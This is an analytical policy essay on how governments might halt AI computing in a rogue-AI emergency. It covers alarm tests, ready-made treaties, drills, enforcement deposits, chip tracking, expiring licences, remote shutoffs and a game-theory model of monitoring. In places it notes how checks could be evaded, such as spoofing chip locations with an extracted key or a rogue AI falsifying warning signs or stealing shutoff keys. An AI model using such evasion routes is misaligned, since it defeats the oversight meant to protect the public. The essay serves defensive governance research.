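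Suppose 5% of suspicious incidents are real emergencies, and that three independent signs each appear in 80% of real cases and 10% of harmless ones. If governments watch for only one sign and raise the alarm whenever it appears, an alarm is about 30% likely to be real. If they require at least two of the three signs, the figure rises to about 63%, and the test catches 90% of real emergencies. Agreeing on the test beforehand would also help each government predict how the others will read the same evidence. The test would not help much if the AI had falsified all three signs, or if the host hid them.

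*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, argues that rivalry between the United States and China makes a binding agreement close to impossible at present. A crisis could change that, so the paper proposes that governments draft treaties now and keep them ready. The drafts would fix the main duties and wording, come in parts that governments can match to the crisis, and rely on existing enforcement bodies. Crossing agreed "red lines" would activate particular protocols.

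Their precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. An American-led draft was ready years before members agreed on the amendment, and it saved time once governments were willing. This is weak evidence about stopping AI computing in an emergency, though, because those governments had no deadline measured in hours.

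An unsigned draft treaty saves writing time, but states must still decide whether to adopt it. Wilkinson and colleagues say that using such a draft would depend on political will at the time. Their work is mostly about the rules that governments might adopt after a crisis. To respond to the crisis itself, states would do better to ratify a treaty beforehand, with duties that take effect only when the trigger occurs. They would then need to agree only that the trigger had occurred.

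Regular drills would reveal some of the states that cannot carry out their share of a shutdown. The campaign group ControlAI, in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, suggests shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months and punishing those that do not comply. Ten minutes a year is a small loss for most users, though hospitals and other critical services would need backups. A drill could expose missing legal powers, outdated phone numbers and machines that restart by themselves. If other states could watch, it would also give them a shared record of success. Such a record helped Weber's groups grow without collapsing.

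Drills reveal much less about willingness. Switching off for five minutes is only a small sacrifice, so a state that intended to refuse in a real emergency would still take part, and it could leave secret hardware out of the drill. A state that failed one drill in four would still have about a 6% chance of passing ten in a row. In the earlier example, each of 20 pivotal states had to be 99.5% reliable to give the stop a 90% chance. Observers relying on drills alone would need to see a state pass about 600 in a row to be 95% confident that it was this reliable, which would take 300 years at two drills a year. Frequent tests of individual data centres would reveal technical faults much sooner.

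### The Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had been presenting Britain as an honest broker since September. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government is putting this effort ahead of a British AI law.

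So far the Compact consists of four aims, which Burnham set out on 30 November 2026. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), governments would agree that:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

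The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20's December summit. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that want to comply with a stop but lack the skills.

The announcement contains no duty to shut anything down, no trigger, no payments and no penalties. Faster reporting could raise other states' confidence in an alarm, but nothing in the Compact yet makes it less profitable to keep computers running. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States, which has shown little interest in global AI rules, could block the Compact or reduce it to general principles. Even a strong text would not bind Malaysia, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, which host large amounts of computing but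 are not G20 members.

### Whether governments would keep their promises

A treaty changes a state's decision only if the state expects the others to keep their promises. Promises to impose penalties are often hard to believe because penalties also hurt the country that imposes them. A government that stops selling chips to a hold-out loses the sales immediately, while all the members share the benefit of any change in the hold-out's behaviour, so each member would rather another one imposed the penalty.

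The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions were unusually credible because members gained from them. Once a country had given up CFCs, its manufacturers wanted protection from foreign rivals that had not. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty might lack both credibility and legitimacy. Restrictions on AI chips fall between these cases. American and Chinese AI companies would be glad to deny chips to their competitors, but chipmakers would lose customers.

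The Kyoto Protocol shows how a penalty can fail even when a treaty specifies it. A country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%. It could avoid this by rejecting a new target or leaving the treaty. Canada was far above its target when it announced its withdrawal in 2011, and it incurred no penalty.

Governments could collect the penalty beforehand so that they wouldn't have to decide later whether to punish. Each would deposit money with a neutral party and lose it automatically if it failed to shut down. In the earlier two-state example, with the lead worth 20, a state gains 3 more by refusing than by stopping if the other stops. A deposit of more than 3 removes that advantage. With a deposit of 10, a state would stop if it were at least 74% sure that the other would. With a deposit above 30, it would stop whatever it expected the other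 to do.

Such a large deposit would be hard to negotiate. It would also lead states to obey alarms they thought were false, which would make dishonest alarms more rewarding. Someone would have to decide whether a state had refused or had tried and failed. And money may not be enough to deter refusal. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, far more than any likely deposit, and Russia went on fighting. But they had not announced that penalty before the invasion, so the case is weak evidence of whether a known penalty would have deterred Russia.

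The other danger is that a government makes its promise sincerely but changes its mind when the emergency comes. Suppose a state thinks there is a 2% chance each year that it will have to carry out a stop, at a loss of 10 units. Its expected loss from membership is only 0.2 units a year, so it would join in return for access to chips worth 1 unit a year. In an emergency, it faces the full loss of 10. Its decision to sign in calm times is therefore weak evidence of what it would do in an emergency.

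Wilkinson and colleagues describe national interests overriding a shared sense of threat in the response to COVID-19. In March 2020, Germany and France restricted exports of masks and other protective equipment, including to Italy, although all three belonged to a single market that was supposed to prevent this. The restrictions lasted only a few weeks, because other EU members and the European Commission objected. In a rogue AI emergency, governments might not have that long to reconsider.

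A stop would therefore be more reliable if each government did not have to decide on it during the emergency. Scher and colleagues mention one way to do this, in which the United States and China let each other install switches that could permanently disable their chip clusters.

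## Monitoring and shutoffs installed before the emergency

A switch that a foreign government can operate would let it shut down chips without the consent of the state hosting them. Few states would accept one, and most of the technical commitments that researchers propose would require them to give up less control. Registers, location checks and inspections leave the decision with the host state but make it hard to refuse a shutdown secretly. Time-limited licences and remote shutoffs could stop the chips without the host's cooperation.

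| Commitment | What happens if a state refuses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Other states know which chips are unaccounted for | Companies keep sales records, but there is no global register |
| Location checks | Other states see that a chip has moved or stopped answering | Prototypes exist; a US bill would allow regulators to require them for exports |
| Inspected data centres | Inspectors see whether known chips are still running | Possible with existing tools |
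| Time-limited licences | Chips stop when nobody renews their licence | A proposal, though some ordinary processors have similar features |
| Remote shutoff | Outsiders stop the chips themselves | Possible for a whole building; much less developed for individual chips |

### Finding and counting the chips

Governments cannot verify that hardware has been shut down if they don't know it exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chipmakers report how many advanced chips they make and who buys them. A chain of custody would record each later change of owner and location. If a company had 10,000 chips on the register but could show inspectors only 9,000, it would have to explain where the others went.

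Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded the readiness of 35 measures that could support a halt. Tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors got the top grade, which means no technological hurdle remains. They urge governments to start soon because tracking gets harder with delay. A register started today would miss the chips that smugglers have already moved.

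A chip could also help prove where it is. A server sends it a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Delaying the reply can only make a chip look farther away. The weak point, according to Scher and Thiergart, is the secret key the chip uses to prove its identity. Anyone who extracted the key could have a machine in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

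In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave location checks built into chips their lowest grade, but the technology now looks closer to use. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for a law requiring chip security measures, says that working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips across all its data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). The industry's trade association called compulsory tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

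Foster co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering adding to its annual defence bill in November 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods and gives it up to a year to impose one. If it chose on-site audits, they would only have to be "periodic", so an operator might have time to move chips before the auditors came. The requirement would also apply only to chips that go abroad, leaving out those in American data centres and those that China makes for itself.

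Inspectors can do much of this work with existing technology. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to check that none are removed. A refusal to let inspectors in is also a warning sign. Nvidia stopped supplying the Malaysian data centre operator Megaspeed in June 2025 after it resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). The cutoff did not affect the chips Megaspeed already had.

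### Checking what the chips are doing

During a halt to training, data centres could keep running for other purposes, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data centre log its chips' work and let inspectors rerun a sample on machines that both sides trust, though they admit that such machines would be difficult to find. The operator would then have to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. If a site with 10,000 chips can account for 99% of its chip-hours in a month, the rest is equivalent to 100 chips running all month, which is far too few to train a leading model.

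Inspectors could instead limit the connections between groups of chips. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, which can carry text answers but not the updates that a large training run needs to share. This method may be losing its value, because researchers at Google DeepMind, cited by Al Ramiah and colleagues, distributed a large training run using about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed. Limiting connections would also do little against a rogue AI, since 128 chips could run nine copies of a large model.

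An emergency stop should be easier to check than a halt to training, at least at known sites, because inspectors only need to see that the machines are off. A data centre that has shut down draws very little power, so a meter and a few cameras could confirm the shutdown within minutes.

### Licences that run out

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe *offline licensing*, in which a chip works for a limited time or number of calculations, then needs a new licence. A regulator could deliver the licence on a physical device, so the system would work even for chips with no internet connection. Intel already sells some processors with features that it can activate after the sale.

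Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that a version using firmware, the software built into a chip, could be ready within a year. A well-funded government might be able to alter the firmware or forge licences. A stronger version, called a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee* (FlexHEG), would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that checks the chip's work and enforces the limits. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that developers could design and test one form of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In September 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues wrote that FlexHEGs were still unavailable and needed significant research.

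For an emergency stop, chip licences that expire after a set time would work better than ones that expire after a set number of calculations, because a government that planned to refuse could save up unused calculations. The length of the licence also matters, because if chips have weekly licences that expire on different days, half of them will still be running three and a half days after renewals stop. A rogue AI that doubled daily could have 11 times as many copies by then, if it found enough hardware.

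Shorter licences would stop chips sooner but cause more accidental shutdowns. If each renewal has a 0.1% chance of failing, a data centre that renews weekly has about a 5% chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year. With daily renewals the chance is 31%, and with hourly renewals a shutdown is almost certain.

Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. Regulators would verify the licence before a chip could connect. He had earlier told Reuters that he wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. Either rule would hinder smugglers, but a check made only when a chip starts or connects would not stop one that was already running.

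### Remote shutoffs and older chips

Barnett and colleagues give their top grade to controls at the level of the data centre, including kill switches, and their lowest grade to controls built into the chips. The quickest remote shutoff to install would therefore be one in the building, for instance on the power supply. The host's engineers could probably bypass it given time. A shutoff inside each chip would be much harder to bypass, but few governments could make chip companies install one.

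The United States could do so, but Congress has been moving the other way. The draft of the Chip Security Act discussed in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* would help governments find chips, but it does not require kill switches and prohibits any feature that could disable a chip without due process.

Any rule for new chips also fails to cover existing ones. If the world's AI computing keeps growing about 2.5 times a year, today's chips will make up 40% of it in one year and 16% in two. A rule that started now would soon cover most AI computing, which would help halt training if the remaining old chips were widely scattered. It would help much less against a rogue AI, because today's chips could run more than three million copies of a large model.

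### Who would hold the switch

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors, and that adding them would help hackers. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

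The Chinese worry was reasonable even if Nvidia's denial was true. A government that could turn off a rival's data centres might do so at the start of a war, or threaten to in a trade dispute. Hackers or a rogue AI might steal the keys. American officials would presumably object just as strongly to a Chinese switch in Virginia. Suspicion alone can encourage China to replace American chips with its own, which makes a switch less useful.

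If the United States and China could each shut off the other's AI chips, fear of retaliation might prevent abuse. But the United States has about seven times as much AI computing as China by Epoch AI's count, so it would lose far more if both used their switches. In a war, China might find that exchange attractive.

Another reply is to split the keys, so that no government can use a switch alone. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss joint keys for controlling the release of new models. Chips would encrypt a model's weights, and several parties would have to agree before anyone could release it. With a shutoff, the host can still refuse if its key is required, and otherwise it has to trust the other holders. Suppose the host and its rival each choose two of five key-holders, they choose the fifth together, and any three can order a shutdown. When the two sides disagree, the fifth holder decides.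 The two governments would have to find someone they both trusted who could decide within hours.

A host could also keep sole control of its switch and let outsiders verify that it has used it. This is the easiest arrangement to accept, because foreigners get no power over the chips and hackers have no foreign-held key to steal. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Such verification would be most useful between states that want to comply but doubt each other, and it could not force an unwilling government to comply.

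Licences that lapse by default would help when a host is slow, confused or out of contact, because the chips would stop unless somebody renewed their licences. As with the ship-boarding agreements, a host's failure to respond would no longer block action. But a rival that controlled renewals could shut down the chips by refusing to renew. One compromise is for each government to license its own chips while foreign inspectors watch. A government that refused a stop would then have to keep issuing licences in front of the inspectors, and could not blame a slow ministry or a missing engineer for the chips still running.

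### How much monitoring two rivals would pay for

Monitoring is useful only if states agree to it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses game theory to work out how much of it two rival powers would accept during a planned pause in AI development. One power leads and the other is six months behind. Each can pause or secretly keep advancing, with these payoffs:

| | The other pauses | The other advances |
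|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This state advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The payoffs are based on assumed values. Each state values survival at 1 and full control over the future at a further 4. If only one state advances, it gets full control; otherwise the two share control equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A state that secretly advances while the other pauses gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both states advance and each gets 1.0.

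Monitoring changes this because a state that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme. The cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce about a cheating state, and w the response window in months. If findings arrive at random, the chance that none arrives in time is e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if:

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

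This simplifies to e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, or:

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w ≈ 0.383/w

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, so w is 12 and the minimum is about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, the average wait for a finding is 31 months.

Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 27 for every unit of m, the rate of findings per month. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each state than a race, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. Deterring cheating requires at least 0.383/w findings a month, where w is the window in months. This minimum equals the maximum when the window is 6.9 months. If the window is any shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating lowers each state's payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

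### Why the agreement runs out of time

The window shrinks even if both states comply perfectly. They have stopped improving their AI, but they keep installing chips, and in the model their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips, so it catches up sooner.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Will both states pay? |
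|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 18.9 | 6.9 | 0.056 | Only just |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

After month 18.9, the states can no longer sustain the agreement, even though the leader's advantage hasn't changed since the pause began. By month 24, enough monitoring would reduce each state's payoff from cooperating to about 0.7, so both would rather race and get 1.0. Even before month 18.9, cooperation isn't guaranteed, because a state that expects its rival to race does best by racing too.

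Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Slow decisions also shorten the agreement. If a government needs two months to restart its programme after a finding, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. Rivals with equal computing have even less time. At the start, a follower six months behind the leader could catch up in 4.4 months.

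A pause could last longer if the two states also stopped installing chips, because growth in installed chips shortens the window in the model. Barnett and colleagues think rivals could easily verify a halt to the production of advanced chips, because the factories are few, large and expensive. Progress in algorithms could still shorten the window. Gan also finds that the agreement would last until month 25.5 if the follower matched the leader's safety research and each could verify the other's, because a safer pause would be worth more to both.

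### Deterring cheating and preventing it

The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating gives only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time, so a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time if a government attempted one. This level deters because a 32% chance of ending up in a race lowers the expected value of cheating to that of cooperating. A government that valued success more highly would not be deterred. For example, if it valued an unanswered advance at 5 instead of 3.2, it would expect about 3.7 from cheating, compared with 2.5 from cooperating.

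To limit a secret advance to a 5% chance of success over 12 months, e^(−12m) must be at most 0.05. That requires m to be at least ln(20)/12, or about 0.25 findings a month, more than four times the maximum of 0.056 that the states will accept. At the higher rate, each state would lose 6.7 to gain only 2.5 from cooperation. At 0.056 findings a month, a secret advance would still have a 51% chance of success.

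Deterrence may be enough between two governments that value the outcomes roughly as Gan assumes, because neither would choose to cheat. But it is a poor standard for an emergency stop that one failure can undo, especially when there are many hosts. Deterrence also works only on someone deciding whether to cheat. A host that doesn't know it has a rogue AI in its data centres isn't making that decision, and the threat of a race would not deter the AI itself.

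### From months to hours

Gan's dates depend on unmeasured payoffs, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Other values can give very different dates. In the simulation that accompanies the game, the risk of catastrophe is 2.3% with cooperation through a three-year pause and 80% with a race from the start. If these risks replace the assumed ones, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible until month 6.1, and the agreement works only from then until month 10.4.

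The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive defeat, even though a leader that waits out the whole pause still finishes first in the simulation. It assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm and that its only drawback is the resources it uses. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a state's security. If the model included this risk, the two powers would accept less monitoring.

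A larger difference is that Gan models a planned pause lasting years, while a stop aimed at a rogue AI would have to work within hours or days. A 95% chance of detecting a refusal within three days would require monitoring that produces about one finding a day, more than 500 times the most that Gan's two states would buy. The punishment in the model would also fail. A state there answers cheating by restarting its own programme, but during a rogue AI emergency, turning its computers back on could give the AI more hardware. Any deterrent would have to come from penalties the states had agreed beforehand.

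Monitoring known data centres that fast may be cheaper than Gan's price implies. Once engineers have installed a power meter, reading it every minute costs little more than reading it once a month. Finding undeclared chips is much harder to automate, so governments would still depend on spies and whistleblowers, who might not report within three days.
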